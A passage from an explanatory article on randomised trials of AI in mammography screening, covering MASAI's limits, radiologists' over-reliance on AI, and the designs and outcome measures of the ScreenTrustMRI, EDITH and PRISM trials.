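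There are good reasons for this. A woman with cancer benefits if the programme finds it, whichever reader or program noticed it first. If an aid causes readers to miss ten cancers they would have found but helps them find thirty they would have missed, rejecting it because of the ten means that twenty fewer women get an earlier diagnosis. A health service also has to choose between complete ways of working, and MASAI compared two of them directly, in ordinary screening and with follow-up that is not possible in a reader study.

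This answer is enough for a programme that resembles the one in Malmö and intends to copy it, but programmes rarely copy every detail. MASAI used one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, and Lång and colleagues say that the results depend on how those radiologists performed. A programme with less experienced readers, or one that wants to show marks on every mammogram, has to guess how well each part of the MASAI procedure would work on its own. American clinics do not use a second reading, so they could not reduce their workload by removing it.

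Measuring the effect of each part separately could also help improve screening. If low scores turned out to make readers miss cancers, a programme could hide the scores and keep the sorting. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may rely on AI too much once prospective studies show it to be safe. A programme that tracks only its overall results would detect such over-reliance late and have trouble finding the cause.

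### Trials under way

The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial uses AI to select women for a further test, not to advise the person reading the mammogram. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the researchers invited women whose mammograms readers had judged negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. They randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI scan or no scan. The main outcome is advanced cancer, including interval cancers, within 27 months. The trial can show whether the AI picks out women who benefit from another test, but not how readers respond to AI output.

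Britain's EDITH trial is much larger. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) promised nearly 700,000 participants and £11 million of funding. It also stated that the technology lets one specialist do safely what now takes two, although that is largely what the trial is supposed to find out. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment until November 2028. The researchers randomise whole clinic days to one of three arms:

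- In the control arm, two people read each mammogram.
- In the replacement arm, one person reads it and the AI then looks for cancers she may have missed.
- In the sorting arm, the AI first rates the likelihood of cancer as low or high. One person reads the low-likelihood mammograms and two read the others, and they know the AI's rating.

In every arm of EDITH, humans arbitrate disagreements. The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers are looking for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. They will do the main analysis before they have the results for interval cancers, which they will count over three years. Each arm should have about 220,000 women. If interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's control group and equally frequent in two arms, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.87 to 1.15,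 or slightly wider after allowing for the grouping by clinic day. EDITH could therefore rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers with AI.

EDITH, like MASAI, mainly compares ways of working, but it could also show how AI affects the people who read the mammograms. In the replacement arm, people read the mammograms before the AI does, so its output cannot sway them. If they detect fewer cancers than the first readers in the control arm, the likely reason is that people search less carefully when software rather than a colleague will check their work. In the sorting arm, two people read the high-likelihood mammograms just as in the control arm, so researchers could measure the effect of the AI's rating if they also ran the software on the control mammograms. The trial's ISRCTN entry lists reader behaviour among the secondary outcomes and describes a planned later study that will run several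 AI systems on the trial's mammograms, which might supply those ratings.

The American PRISM trial comes closest to isolating the effect of advice. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, it will randomise hundreds of thousands of mammograms to be read by a radiologist alone or by a radiologist with AI. Both groups have the same number of readers, so a difference in detection or recall would come from what the AI shows the radiologist and how she responds. PRISM uses Transpara, the same software as MASAI, which should help to separate the effect of the software's advice from the effect of its sorting. Joann Elmore, one of the trial's two lead investigators, says the team wants to know "whether AI helps or hinders — and for whom".

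PRISM's basic comparison will give only the aided share minus the hindered share. To estimate harm on the cancers that the AI gets wrong, the researchers would have to run the AI on the unaided group's mammograms too and compare the groups on those cancers alone. They would also need follow-up for interval cancers, because the detection rate will not include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. UCLA's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance* (2025), which appears to be the trial's protocol, mentions only detection and recall rates in its title.
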